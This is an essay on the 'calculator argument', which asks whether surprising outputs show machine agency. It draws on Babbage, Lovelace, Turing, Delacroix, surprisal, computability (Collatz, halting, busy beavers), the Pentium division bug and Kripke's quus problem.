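# Calculators, programmed machines and AI: do surprising outputs show agency?

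## The argument, from Babbage's engine to Turing

The calculator argument is about whether surprising behaviour in a machine is a sign of agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Someone may type a long sum into a calculator, get an unexpected answer, and find on checking that it is correct. The calculator has surprised its user while doing only what its makers built it to do, and nobody supposes that it wanted anything. Many people reason the same way about artificial intelligence. A system may produce a game move or a piece of computer code that astonishes even its developers, but people who reason this way see no evidence of agency in that, because the system is still a machine doing what it was built to do.

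The reasoning is much older than electronic computers. In the 1830s Charles Babbage, an English mathematician, used a calculating machine to startle his visitors and make a point about the laws of nature. Ada Lovelace, who had seen that machine at seventeen, wrote in 1843 that Babbage's next design could not originate anything. In 1950 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, recast her remark as the claim that a machine can never surprise us, and argued against it. The modern argument draws on all three, and some of its problems come from treating their different points as one.

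Theories of agency agree that an agent acts in pursuit of goals, but differ on what else it needs. Surprise here means a mismatch between an output and what a particular observer expected, so the same output can surprise one person and not another. A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. A neural network is a large calculation whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training automatically adjusts those numbers using data or rewards. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. "AI agent" is the industry's term for a language model that takes many steps with tools, such as a web browser, but the name does not settle whether the system has agency.

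### Babbage's engine

Babbage designed his Difference Engine to calculate and print mathematical tables by the method of finite differences, which replaces multiplication with repeated addition. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7. Each gap is 2 larger than the last, so adding 2 to the latest gap and then adding the result to the latest square gives the next square. Babbage never completed the machine, but by 1833 he had a working portion, which Wolfram, in *Untangling the Tale of Ada Lovelace*, describes as a hand-cranked device two feet high with 2,000 brass parts.

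In June of that year Lovelace, then Ada Byron, came to see it with her mother. It captivated them both, according to *The Early Mathematical Education of Ada Lovelace* (2023), and Lady Byron called it a "thinking machine". In a letter of 21 June, quoted in part in *Enchantress of Numbers*, she reported that the machine had squared and cubed several numbers and found the root of a quadratic equation. She admitted that she only faintly understood how it worked. She also wrote that Babbage had told them the machine could count regularly from 1 to 10,000 and then carry on according to a new ratio.

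Babbage published a grander version of this example in *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837; text on The Victorian Web). He asks the reader to imagine sitting in front of a weight-driven engine whose wheel shows 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, and to consider how long it would take to become convinced that the engine will go on adding one. He thought few people would have any doubt left after five hundred terms. The engine continues this way up to 100,000,001, which would take more than three years at one number a second. The next two numbers are 100,010,002 and 100,030,003.

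The Victorian Web also has a page about Babbage with a longer run of the figures. A pattern appears once each number stands beside the expected one:

| Expected | Shown | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000,001 | 100,000,001 | 0 |
| 100,000,002 | 100,010,002 | 10,000 × 1 |
| 100,000,003 | 100,030,003 | 10,000 × 3 |
| 100,000,004 | 100,060,004 | 10,000 × 6 |
| 100,000,005 | 100,100,005 | 10,000 × 10 |

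The multipliers 1, 3, 6 and 10 are triangular numbers (1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on), so the *k*-th number after 100,000,001 exceeds the expected one by 10,000 × *k*(*k* + 1)/2. The change is slight in terms of the differences between successive numbers, though it looks violent. Up to 100,000,001, each number is 1 larger than the last. After that, the difference grows by 10,000 at each step, to 10,001, then 20,001, then 30,001, which still requires only addition. Babbage remarked that the mechanism for changing the calculation was of the simplest kind.

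The new law holds for 2,761 terms. At the 2,762nd, another law takes over, also connected with triangular numbers but in a different way. That one holds for about 1,430 terms, the next for about 950, and others follow, all without anyone touching the machine. Babbage argued that "add one" had never been the true law of the engine, although a hundred million cases supported it. The number 100,010,002 followed from the original setting of the wheels as strictly as any number before it.

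Babbage wanted the example for a dispute in theology. The Earl of Bridgewater's will had paid for eight treatises on the evidence of God's power and wisdom in nature, and Babbage added an uninvited ninth. As Bullock explains in *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason*, geologists of the time saw sudden jumps in the fossil record, with very different creatures in successive layers of rock. Catastrophists took the jumps as signs of miracles, in which God had broken the laws of nature, while uniformitarians held that unchanging processes had produced the whole record. Babbage's engine gave the uniformitarians an example of a jump that needed no intervention. In *Argument from Laws intermitting*, a later chapter of the treatise, Babbage added a version in which the engine shows square numbers for thousands of years, then a single cube, then squares again until it wears out, all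 from its first setting. He argued that a miracle might be like that cube and fulfil a wider law that observers had not grasped.

Surprise was part of Babbage's method when he demonstrated the working portion of his engine at his home in Marylebone, London. According to Bullock, he surprised a stream of guests from society and academia. Bullock compares his approach to that of a stage magician, whose audience had to feel its own reasoning fail. In the chapter on miracles in his 1864 memoir (Standard Ebooks edition), Babbage recalled inviting two friends from Ireland, Dr Lloyd and Dr Robinson, to breakfast some months after the finished portion had moved from the workshop to his drawing-room.

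Babbage also described a second engine, which its maker must readjust before every change of law. It shows the same figures as the first, so someone who saw only the figures could not tell the two engines apart. Babbage asked which maker had shown more skill, and expected everyone to choose the one whose engine needed no readjustment. In this early version of the argument, the machine's builder gets the credit for the surprise.

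Babbage made two admissions in the treatise that are hard to reconcile with that verdict. He wrote that every later change of law followed necessarily from the mechanism, but that mathematics could not yet predict when the more distant ones would begin. He also admitted that he had not set out to give the engine these powers. He had made it very general, knew that it contained "much more than I had leisure to study", and noticed the changing laws when he examined it afterwards. The first change of law surprised only the guests, but the timing of the later ones would have surprised Babbage too.

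### Lovelace on originating

Babbage's next and more ambitious design, the Analytical Engine, would have taken its instructions from punched cards. According to *An Enchantress of Number?*, it would have been the world's first general-purpose computer if anyone had built it. In 1843 Lovelace published an English translation of an article about the engine by the Italian mathematician Luigi Menabrea, and added seven long notes, lettered A to G.

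Note G, as reprinted on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, opens by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. Lovelace wrote that people tend to overrate a new thing and then undervalue it when they discover their mistake. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths. Its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

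Lovelace nevertheless thought the engine could produce unexpected results. In Note F she pointed out that it could solve a formula that nobody had worked out, provided that someone knew the series of operations. Different astronomers, for example, had obtained the same sign and amount for only about 101 of some 295 coefficients in the theory of the moon's motion, and the engine would remove the errors of computation among them. She also suggested inventing arbitrary laws for series and running them on the engine, to get results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She expected little practical use from this and called it a kind of philosophical amusement. But since she thought it possible, she cannot have meant that users would foresee every result when she denied that the engine could originate anything.

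Note G contains an accidental example. It ends with a table of steps for computing the Bernoulli numbers, and one division in the printed table has its dividend and divisor swapped. An engine that executed every step as printed would have produced a wrong number, surprising anyone who trusted the table.

### Turing on surprise

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a computer that answers typed questions could pass for a human being. He went through nine objections and named the sixth after Lovelace. In his mild reading of her, the evidence available to her had given her no reason to believe that such machines could originate anything, and she was not obliged to claim all that could be claimed for them.

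Turing then considered two rewordings of the objection. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he answered that nobody can be certain his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by his teachers. He preferred the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could meet it directly. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote. He admitted that this happened because he did too little calculation to know what to expect, or did it in a hurry, assuming for instance that the voltage was the same at two points. By the time he ran the experiment he had forgotten the assumption, so the result surprised him.

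Turing expected a critic to reply that such surprises come from a creative act in his own mind and reflect no credit on the machine. He thought this reply led away from surprise and back to consciousness, which he had discussed under another objection. He added that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when it comes from a man or a book. But if a book can surprise its reader, surprise does not distinguish things that think from things that don't. Turing's example of the forgotten voltages refutes only the claim that machines never surprise us. He traced that claim to the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once.

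Near the end of the paper, while discussing machines that learn, Turing returned to the saying that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. In a footnote he asked the reader to compare Lovelace's own statement, which "does not contain the word 'only'". Lovelace wrote that the engine can do anything for which people can supply the instructions. Adding "only" means that it can do nothing else, and anyone who cites her against thinking machines needs that stronger claim.

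Turing took this up again in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the Turing Digital Archive dates to 15 May 1951, on the BBC's Third Programme. He granted that the rest of Lovelace's passage makes it tempting to read "only" into her statement, and that her words described very well how people used computers at the time. A mathematician planned the whole procedure beforehand, and the less doubt there was about the outcome, the better. Turing also accepted part of the limit, that a machine can do only what we actually order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But he argued that the people who give the orders need not know what the orders will lead to, any more than someone who plants a seed needs to understand germination.

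Turing then made a much bolder claim than in his 1950 reply about voltages, where he had used surprises to rebut a generalisation about machines. If a program results in the machine's doing "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, and that the originality did not lie entirely with the programmers.

Babbage's engine is a good test of Turing's 1951 proposal. After long runs, the law its output followed would change. These changes were interesting, at least to Babbage, and he could not anticipate when they would come, so by Turing's standard the engine seems to have originated something. Babbage took the same changes as proof of the maker's skill, and the two men could have disagreed about this even if they agreed on how the engine worked.

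### Delacroix's criticism

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, thinks that Turing changed the subject. Lovelace wrote about originating and never mentioned surprise, and neither implies the other. A rainbow can surprise someone without originating anything. A friend's new theorem may be original yet surprise nobody who knows the friend. And someone can follow instructions exactly and still astonish an audience, if their author designed the instructions for that purpose.

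Delacroix objects that Turing's 1951 remark makes originality depend entirely on the person who receives the result. An attentive mother may be unable to predict what her toddler will do from day to day, but she does not call the toddler original for that reason. Turing did require the result to be interesting as well as unanticipated, but Delacroix points out that he said little about what makes a result interesting.

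She then distinguishes trivial from non-trivial surprises. Trivial surprises arise because people can store and process only so much information; Turing's voltages are an example. Non-trivial surprises lead people to question their understanding of themselves or the world. One of her examples is "move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. No expert had anticipated the value of the move, and it forced experts to reconsider the game. In her view, the program found one of the many moves the rules allow but originated nothing; the experts did the originating when they saw what the move called into question. She argues that originating something takes an effort to interpret people's shared expectations and to challenge them while remaining intelligible. She calls a surprise that results from such an effort "co-produced", and she finds no such effort in AlphaGo.

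The distinction between surprising and originating is hard to dispute, and the examples of the rainbow and the theorem are enough to establish it. It counts more against what Turing said in 1951 than against what he wrote in 1950, when he presented surprise as a variant of Lovelace's objection and answered it as one. Delacroix's own account of originating is more contestable. She holds that an artist has originated something only if the work has a future and changes what others do. AlphaGo's move meets that test fairly well, but she excludes it because of how it came about. A reader can reject this account and still accept the distinction between kinds of surprise. She lists rainbows alongside artworks and encounters with other people as possible causes of non-trivial surprise, so even a surprise that overturns what an observer believed may have no agent behind it.

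### The argument in steps

Babbage wrote about laws and their makers, Lovelace about originating, and Turing about thinking. The calculator argument puts the matter in terms of agency. With a premise that usually goes unstated written in, it runs like this:

1. A device can surprise its user while doing only what its makers built it to do.
2. Some devices that do this, such as pocket calculators, are not agents.
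3. So a surprising output can come from a device that is not an agent.
4. So surprise alone does not show that a device is an agent. (*The narrow conclusion.*)
5. An agent must perform acts of its own, and whatever a device does because its makers built it to do so is their act.
6. So a device that does what its makers built it to do is not an agent. (*The wide conclusion.*)

The narrow conclusion is about evidence, and it leaves open whether any particular device is an agent. Similarly, a cough alone does not show that someone has pneumonia, but that does not mean people who cough are healthy. The wide conclusion is about the devices themselves. It would rule out agency in any machine that did what its makers built it to do, however it behaved.

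The reasoning holds up well as far as the narrow conclusion. Babbage's engine and Turing's voltages both illustrate the first premise, and hardly anyone disputes that a pocket calculator is not an agent. But people believe this because they know roughly how a calculator works and see nothing in it that pursues a goal, not because they have studied its surprising outputs. To be confident that a less familiar kind of device pursues no goal, people have to examine the device itself, because comparing it with a calculator cannot show this.

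The wide conclusion depends entirely on the fifth step, the claim that what a device does because of its makers is their act and not its own. Babbage's way of giving credit suggests this step, since if all the skill is the maker's, perhaps the deed is too. But someone can deserve credit for a deed without doing it. A music teacher deserves some of the credit for a pupil's playing, though it is the pupil who plays. Lovelace's sentence doesn't support the step unless the missing "only" is added, and even then it is about originating.

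The remaining argument is from experience. The clocks, calculators and washing machines most people have known did what they were built to do, and none was an agent. Turing suspected that most beliefs about what machines will never do come from generalising in this way. People see thousands of machines, each designed for a very limited purpose, and conclude that all machines must be like that. Babbage's imaginary reader reasoned in much the same way after seeing a hundred million numbers in the series.

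The fifth step also depends on the phrase "built to do", which is less definite than it sounds. Babbage had his engine's wheels made to calculate tables, and found afterwards that it could follow laws that change.

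## How a device can surprise the person who built it

The same wheel could surprise Babbage's guests far more than it surprised him, but even he could not foresee everything it would show.

### Measuring surprise

Surprisal puts a number on this. If an observer gave an output the probability *p* before seeing it, its surprisal for that observer, in bits, is

−log₂ *p*

Someone who gives a coin a 1/2 chance of landing heads gets 1 bit of surprise when it does. An event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits, as much as ten heads in a row, and an event the observer was certain of carries none. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) gives the same formula as a measure of how informative a statement is, because a statement is more informative the less people expect it.

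The surprisal for Babbage's imaginary guest depends on the probability that the guest gave to a break in the series. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for such cases. Someone who starts with no idea how often a thing happens, and then sees it happen *n* times out of *n*, should put the chance of its happening again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the chance of its failing to happen at 1/(*n* + 2). Laplace famously applied the rule to the sunrise. Babbage used 1/(*n* + 2) for the chance that a dead person would rise, given only that nobody had done so before.

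Babbage thought few people would have any doubt left after 500 regular terms. At that point, the rule gives a break a chance of 1 in 502, so a break would carry about 9 bits of surprisal. After 100 million terms, the chance is about 1 in 100 million and the surprisal is 26.6 bits, nearly as much as 27 heads in a row. The man who set the engine saw the same number, 100,010,002, but he knew when the first change would come, so he gave it a probability of 1 and his surprisal was zero.

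The figure of 26.6 bits depends heavily on how the guest reasons, and it can change while the engine stays the same. Laplace's rule treats each term as a fresh draw, like a ball from an urn, but a wheel driven by gears doesn't work that way. A guest who had heard rumours about Babbage's demonstrations would have thought a break much more likely. A guest who restarted the count under the new law would give the next break, after 2,761 terms, a chance of 1 in 2,763, which is only 11.4 bits.

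The formula can give the wrong result for people who know how a device works. By the ordinary laws of probability, whatever follows logically from something certain is also certain. Babbage knew the setting of the wheels, and every later number followed from it, so according to the formula none of those numbers could have surprised him. The formula fits real people only if their probabilities reflect what they have worked out.

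### Consequences nobody has worked out

Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that people see every consequence of what they know. He allowed that this assumption is often useful, but he thought that those who forget it is false go on to suppose that there is "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences".

Logicians have made the same assumption an explicit principle, called logical omniscience, under which anyone who knows something also knows everything that follows from it. In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, Abramsky (2014) considers this plainly untrue of real people and connects it with the seemingly naive question of why anyone computes. The program and its input together imply the output, so computing it seems to add nothing. An eminent physicist once challenged Abramsky to explain how he could say that information increases in a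 computation when the standard mathematical theory of information does not allow it. Abramsky admits that his answer was not very convincing.

He suggests that people who have a program and its input know the output only implicitly, because they have a recipe for finding it. They know it explicitly once they have the number written out in digits. Computing makes the knowledge explicit, which takes steps and working space. What counts as a gain also depends on what someone wants, so going from 3 × 5 to 15 helps a person looking for a product, and going from 15 to 3 × 5 helps a person looking for prime factors.

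Logic raises a similar puzzle. If the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, the argument should teach nobody anything. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this a "scandal of deduction" in a passage that D'Agostino and Floridi quote. He imagined a clever freshman who hears that logical reasoning has no factual content and asks in what sense it can give anyone new information.

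Hintikka's answer starts from the idea that a statement informs people by ruling out possibilities. But Hintikka (2005) explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that a statement does not always show everything it rules out. Some possibilities look open until somebody makes the inference that removes them. Depth information excludes these merely apparent possibilities, and deduction cannot increase it. Surface information counts them as open until somebody removes them, so deduction can increase it. Hintikka proposed measuring surface information by how hard it is to eliminate the merely apparent possibilities.

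Babbage's position fits this description well. The setting of the wheels allowed only one series of numbers, so he had all the depth information there was. At the surface level, he still saw many possible dates for the later changes, and running the engine was one way to rule out the wrong ones.

Hintikka's technical theory is narrower than this suggests. D'Agostino and Floridi object that it applies only to a restricted set of arguments about relations. It treats every argument in the elementary logic of "and", "or" and "not" as uninformative, because a mechanical method can check them all. The method lists every combination of true and false for the sentences involved. Ten sentences give 1,024 combinations, which is manageable, but a hundred give about 10³⁰. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that this checking problem belongs with a large class of hard problems, where a fast method for one would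 yield a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

An old puzzle shows on a small scale how a conclusion can be hard to see even when it follows by elementary logic. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. It is easy to think the answer depends on whether Anne is married, since to see that it doesn't, one has to suppose something about her that the premises do not contain.

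D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary suppositions "virtual information". They count an argument as uninformative only if it can do without them, and they rank other arguments by how deeply the suppositions must be nested. Checking an argument takes more work at each higher level. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) identify conceptual and technical difficulties in Hintikka's account and extend the approach to the logic he had in mind. On both proposals, a reasoner can be surprised without having been careless, because someone who understands every premise may still have a good deal of work to do.

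### Hidden rules

A device can also surprise people because they have never seen its rule. Turing set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for an untried number.

Turing was answering an argument that human beings cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs what they do. He pointed out that failing to find laws of behaviour does not show that there are none. If observation could always uncover such laws, someone watching a machine should be able to learn to predict it within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". But at two seconds a reply, a thousand years allows only about 16 billion questions, fewer than two in every million of the possible ones. Asking them all would take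 roughly 600 million years.

Someone who finds a pattern in the replies need not ask every question. If Turing's units were binary digits, about twenty replies could in principle contain enough information to identify the program. But without a clever shortcut, finding it would mean searching some 10³⁰¹ candidates. Turing issued a challenge and did not prove that no shortcut existed. With the program in front of him, he could have worked out any reply by hand, so the builder can avoid this kind of surprise.

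### Simple rules with long histories

Revealing the rule does not always help much. Take any whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one. Then do the same to the result, and keep going. The German mathematician Lothar Collatz introduced the problem in 1937, and anyone can try it on a pocket calculator. These are the results for four neighbouring numbers:

| Starting number | Steps to reach 1 | Highest number on the way |
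|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 88 |
| 26 | 10 | 40 |
| 27 | 111 | 9,232 |
| 28 | 18 | 52 |

The Collatz rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 26, repeating the rule reaches 1 in ten steps. Someone who has just watched this would probably not expect 27 to climb above nine thousand, even though they know the rule and the starting number and can do all the arithmetic.

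This surprise comes from the work that prediction takes, rather than from imprecise measurement, which is one reason weather forecasts go wrong. Turing observed that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He wrote that digital machines are free of this problem because they move between quite distinct states. Someone who knows the state of such a machine reasonably well at one moment can know it reasonably well any number of steps later. But Turing was writing about what it is possible to predict, and an observer who knows exactly whether a number is 26 or 27 must still go through the steps to predict what follows.

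One shortcut is that any number of the form 4*a* + 1, with *a* at least 1, reaches 3*a* + 1 three steps later, so 25 goes to 19. Each odd number in a sequence is also typically about three-quarters of the previous odd number, which suggests that sequences should eventually drift downwards, but this average is little help in predicting what 27 will do. Computers have checked every starting number up to about 2.36 × 10²¹ and all of them reach 1, though nobody has proved that every number does.

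### No shortcut for every program

No general method can predict what every program will do without running it. A result that goes back to Turing's work in the 1930s shows that this is true even for the basic question of whether a program will ever stop, known as the halting problem.

The proof starts by assuming that a checking program can always predict correctly whether a program will stop. A second program runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of the prediction. It runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops at once if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. Either prediction is wrong, so no checker can be right about every program.

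Some people took results like this to show that human minds are superior to machines. Turing replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. Nor has anyone shown that the builders of a device can do what the checker cannot.

The theorem is about machines with unlimited storage. A real machine has a finite number of states, so if it has no random elements and runs without outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and loop. In principle one could find out which by waiting, but the wait may be hopelessly long, since Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester machine at about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

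The halting problem also arises for very small machines, as the busy beaver game shows. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the game in 1962. It uses Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. At each step the machine reads a 0 or a 1, and a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. A machine with five states needs a table of only ten entries. Every machine starts on a tape of zeros, and some never stop. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before stopping.

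Anyone who knew S(*n*) could settle the halting problem for all *n*-state machines starting on a blank tape. They would run each machine for S(*n*) steps, and any machine still going after that would never stop. So no program can calculate S(*n*) for every *n*. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A modern computer can easily run it to the end, but it was hard to prove that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted that nobody would ever prove it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration, most of whose contributors had no academic post, produced the proof in the spring of 2024. The proof determines whether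 each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and a proof assistant, software that checks formal proofs, has verified every step.

None of the general methods worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then settles into a permanent loop. This is the reverse of what Babbage's imaginary guest saw, which was a regular series turning into something else. At a billion steps a second, an observer of Skelet #1 would have to wait more than 10³⁵ years to see the loop begin.

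Some questions about six-state machines were still open when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. The best-known example is Antihydra. Whether it stops depends on a sequence that starts at 8, in which each number is one and a half times the last, rounded down where necessary: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. Antihydra stops only if the odd numbers in the sequence ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. A probabilistic estimate of the chance of this has more than 224 million zeros between the decimal point and the first other digit. Anyone who trusted that estimate would get about 745 million bits of surprise if Antihydra stopped.

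The estimate is not a proof, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that such reasoning is open to dispute. A bad probabilistic model can imply that a machine is certain to stop even when mathematicians have proved that it never will. A very large surprisal may therefore be due more to the observer's model than to the machine.

### Random elements and faults

All the devices so far are fully determined by their rules and starting positions, but builders can also add chance on purpose. Turing described computers with an instruction such as "throw the die and put the resulting number into store 1000". He noted that people sometimes describe such a machine as having free will, a phrase he would not use himself. Each throw of a fair die gives everyone, including the person who installed it, about 2.6 bits of surprise, but it brings the machine no closer to having a goal.

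Turing added that watching a machine will not normally reveal whether it contains a random element, since a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π could look much the same. Each digit gives about 3.3 bits of information to an observer who considers all ten digits equally likely, but none to an observer who knows the source and has the digits to hand. So people cannot tell from surprise alone whether a machine is working by chance or by rule.

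Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which its output is false. A worn gear in Babbage's engine could cause an error of functioning, while an engine in perfect order would have produced an error of conclusion if it had followed the misprinted division in Lovelace's table. Turing pointed out that a machine that generalises from experience must be expected to reach false conclusions occasionally, even when nothing has broken. A surprising wrong answer is therefore not always a sign of a fault.

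### Whether it is only ignorance

A natural reply is that, chance aside, these surprises come only from the observer's ignorance. The philosopher Carl Hempel took a similar view of mathematics in a 1945 passage that D'Agostino and Floridi quote. He wrote that a theorem contains nothing objectively new compared with the postulates behind it, although it may be "psychologically new" to people who had not noticed what the postulates committed them to.

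The reply is right that surprise depends on the observer, which is why surprisal cannot be calculated without an observer's probability. The word "only" is harder to defend, because it suggests that a better-informed person would have expected the result. This is true of Turing's hidden program and of the first break in Babbage's series. But someone surprised by the Collatz sequence from 27 already has all the information and lacks just the result of 111 small sums, which they can do themselves or leave to a device.

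D'Agostino and Floridi make a related point against Hempel's picture. In long arguments, they say, people may be able to look for the conclusion, but no mechanical procedure would have time to finish the search. Even with unlimited time, no method can determine for every program whether it will halt. Builders face these limits too, because they can know all the parts of a device without knowing the consequences of putting them together.

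A table of twelve entries fixes everything Antihydra will ever do, yet the people who know it best could not prove whether it stops. So a device that nobody would call an agent can be fully determined and still remain unpredictable. Such devices need not be rare. Turing thought that most programs we could put into a machine would make it do something we could not make sense of at all.

This strengthens the narrow conclusion. If the ordinary limits of calculation are enough to explain why an output surprised somebody, the surprise alone is no reason to add a goal to the explanation. This explanation doesn't support the wide conclusion, because something predictable can still be an agent, as is a man who orders the same lunch every day because he wants it.

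## What "only doing what it was built to do" means

The man who orders the same lunch every day is predictable, but nobody built him to order it. The calculator argument relies on that difference, since it starts from devices that do only what their makers built them to do. The phrase can mean at least four things:

| Reading | Claim about the device | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | It behaves as its parts and the laws of physics make it behave | Nothing, as far as anyone knows |
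| Program | It carries out the instructions that someone wrote for it | A circuit that fails |
| Specification | It meets a statement of what it is supposed to do | A mistake in its design, program or manufacture |
| Purpose | It gives its makers what they wanted from it | Any of these faults, or a specification that asks for the wrong thing |

All four are true of a calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2, so people rarely have reason to separate them in everyday life. When something goes wrong, some can be true while others are false. Raphael (1977), in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 2*, wrote that a computer will always do exactly what it is instructed to do, unless a circuit has failed. A computer with a failed circuit is not carrying out its program, but it still follows the laws of physics.

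Some early Intel 386 processors had this kind of problem. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), the chip's layout left too little electrical margin, so it multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and frequency. Intel labelled the faulty chips "16 BIT S/W ONLY" and sold them for use with 16-bit software, which works with shorter numbers. The chips themselves were unchanged, but they met this new specification, whereas they had failed the original one.

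In Turing's terms, the 386 made errors of functioning. Errors of conclusion, or false outputs, can arise only when people attach a meaning to a machine's output. A machine that types "0 = 1" all day may be working perfectly, and its output is false only because people read the marks as an equation. An engine that followed Lovelace's misprinted table would likewise have carried out its program without meeting its specification.

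A false output can even be what the makers wanted. Turing expected a machine programmed for his test to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect answers would reveal that it was a computer. A sample answer in his paper gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621, which is 100 too small, though Turing did not comment on the error.

### The Pentium division fault

In 1994 Intel's new Pentium processor became famous for errors in division. When dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the chip gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Multiplying the chip's full answer by 3,145,727 gives a number 256 less than 4,195,835.

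The Pentium does something like school long division. It chooses one digit of the answer at a time, but it works in base four and looks up each digit in a table of 2,048 cells. Digits may be negative, so a later digit can correct an earlier one that was too high. In base ten, for instance, an answer of 29 can start with a 3 if the next digit is −1, because 30 − 1 is 29. Five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0 instead, an error that leaves a remainder too large for later digits to correct. Only about one random division in 9 billion reaches a bad cell, but any division that does goes wrong in the same way every time.

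The chip was undamaged and behaved exactly as its circuits determined, but it failed to meet its specification, an industry standard under which the results of basic arithmetic should be accurate to the last binary digit. It also failed to carry out the division instructions in its users' programs.

Whether this was an error of functioning depends on which stage of the design one means. Intel said that a script had left out five entries while transferring the table to the circuit. If so, the circuit differed from the table the engineers had designed. *Intel's $475 million error* gives a different explanation, based on examining the chip's transistors under a microscope. Sixteen entries were missing, eleven of them harmlessly, in a pattern that suggests a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. If that is right, the circuit matched the designed table, but the table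 was wrong. On both accounts the chip gave a false quotient, which is an error of conclusion.

People also disagreed about whether the chip still served its purpose. Intel calculated that a typical user would hit the fault once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, suggested that customers could hit it every few days, and stopped shipping Pentium computers. Only Nicely, a mathematician researching prime numbers, seems to have noticed the fault in actual use. So the chip probably served nearly all its users well, even though it broke its specification. Intel still agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

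A device can also meet its specification without serving its purpose. Plough's *Computers Can't Do Math* (2024), a magazine essay, explains that 32-bit float, a format computers often use to store numbers, cannot hold 16,777,217. A program that counts in this format by adding 1 will reach 16,777,216 and, with the usual rounding, stay there. Each addition still meets the standard, because the format can hold no number closer to the true sum, but the program no longer counts.

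### Which function a calculator computes

Specifications and purposes come from people. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that an engineer could not find out what a calculator was built to do just by examining its insides, because nothing physical about the machine determines which function it computes.

Kripke's 1982 book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* starts with an example about a person, which is described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic says the answer should have been 5. The sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean "quus", a rule that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done before fits both rules. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57,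 but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition.

An eight-digit calculator raises the same problem. It can show nothing above 99,999,999, so consider a rule ⊕ that matches addition up to that point:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* + *y* is at most 99,999,999

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5, otherwise

The calculator can show the sums of about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs of whole numbers. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 58 days, and every answer would fit both addition and ⊕. For larger sums the calculator shows an error sign, which is not the correct answer under either rule. To say that it adds, people must treat the error sign as a limit of the device rather than as its answer. They may say that it would show the correct sum if it had more digits. But a calculator with more digits needs more parts, and nothing in the existing one determines how those parts would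 work.

Breakdowns cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a worn contact makes a calculator show 13 for 7 + 5. One could call it a broken adding machine, or a working machine that follows a different rule, under which 7 and 5 make 13. The parts are the same under either description. Any step in a calculation may count as normal for one function and as a breakdown for another, so ten steps with two readings each allow 1,024 combinations. The faulty Pentium likewise correctly computed a function that matches division except in about one case in 9 billion.

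Kripke answers that the designers' intentions decide the matter. The calculator adds because its makers meant it to add, and the Pentium's wrong results counted as errors in division because Intel meant it to divide. According to Buechner's *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), Kripke gave a fuller version of the argument in talks in the early 1980s but never published it. Buechner applies the argument to the ordinary view that computers are physical machines for performing computations, and thinks that without a solution we may never know what computers are. He leaves open which user of a computer decides its function, and what that user would need to know.

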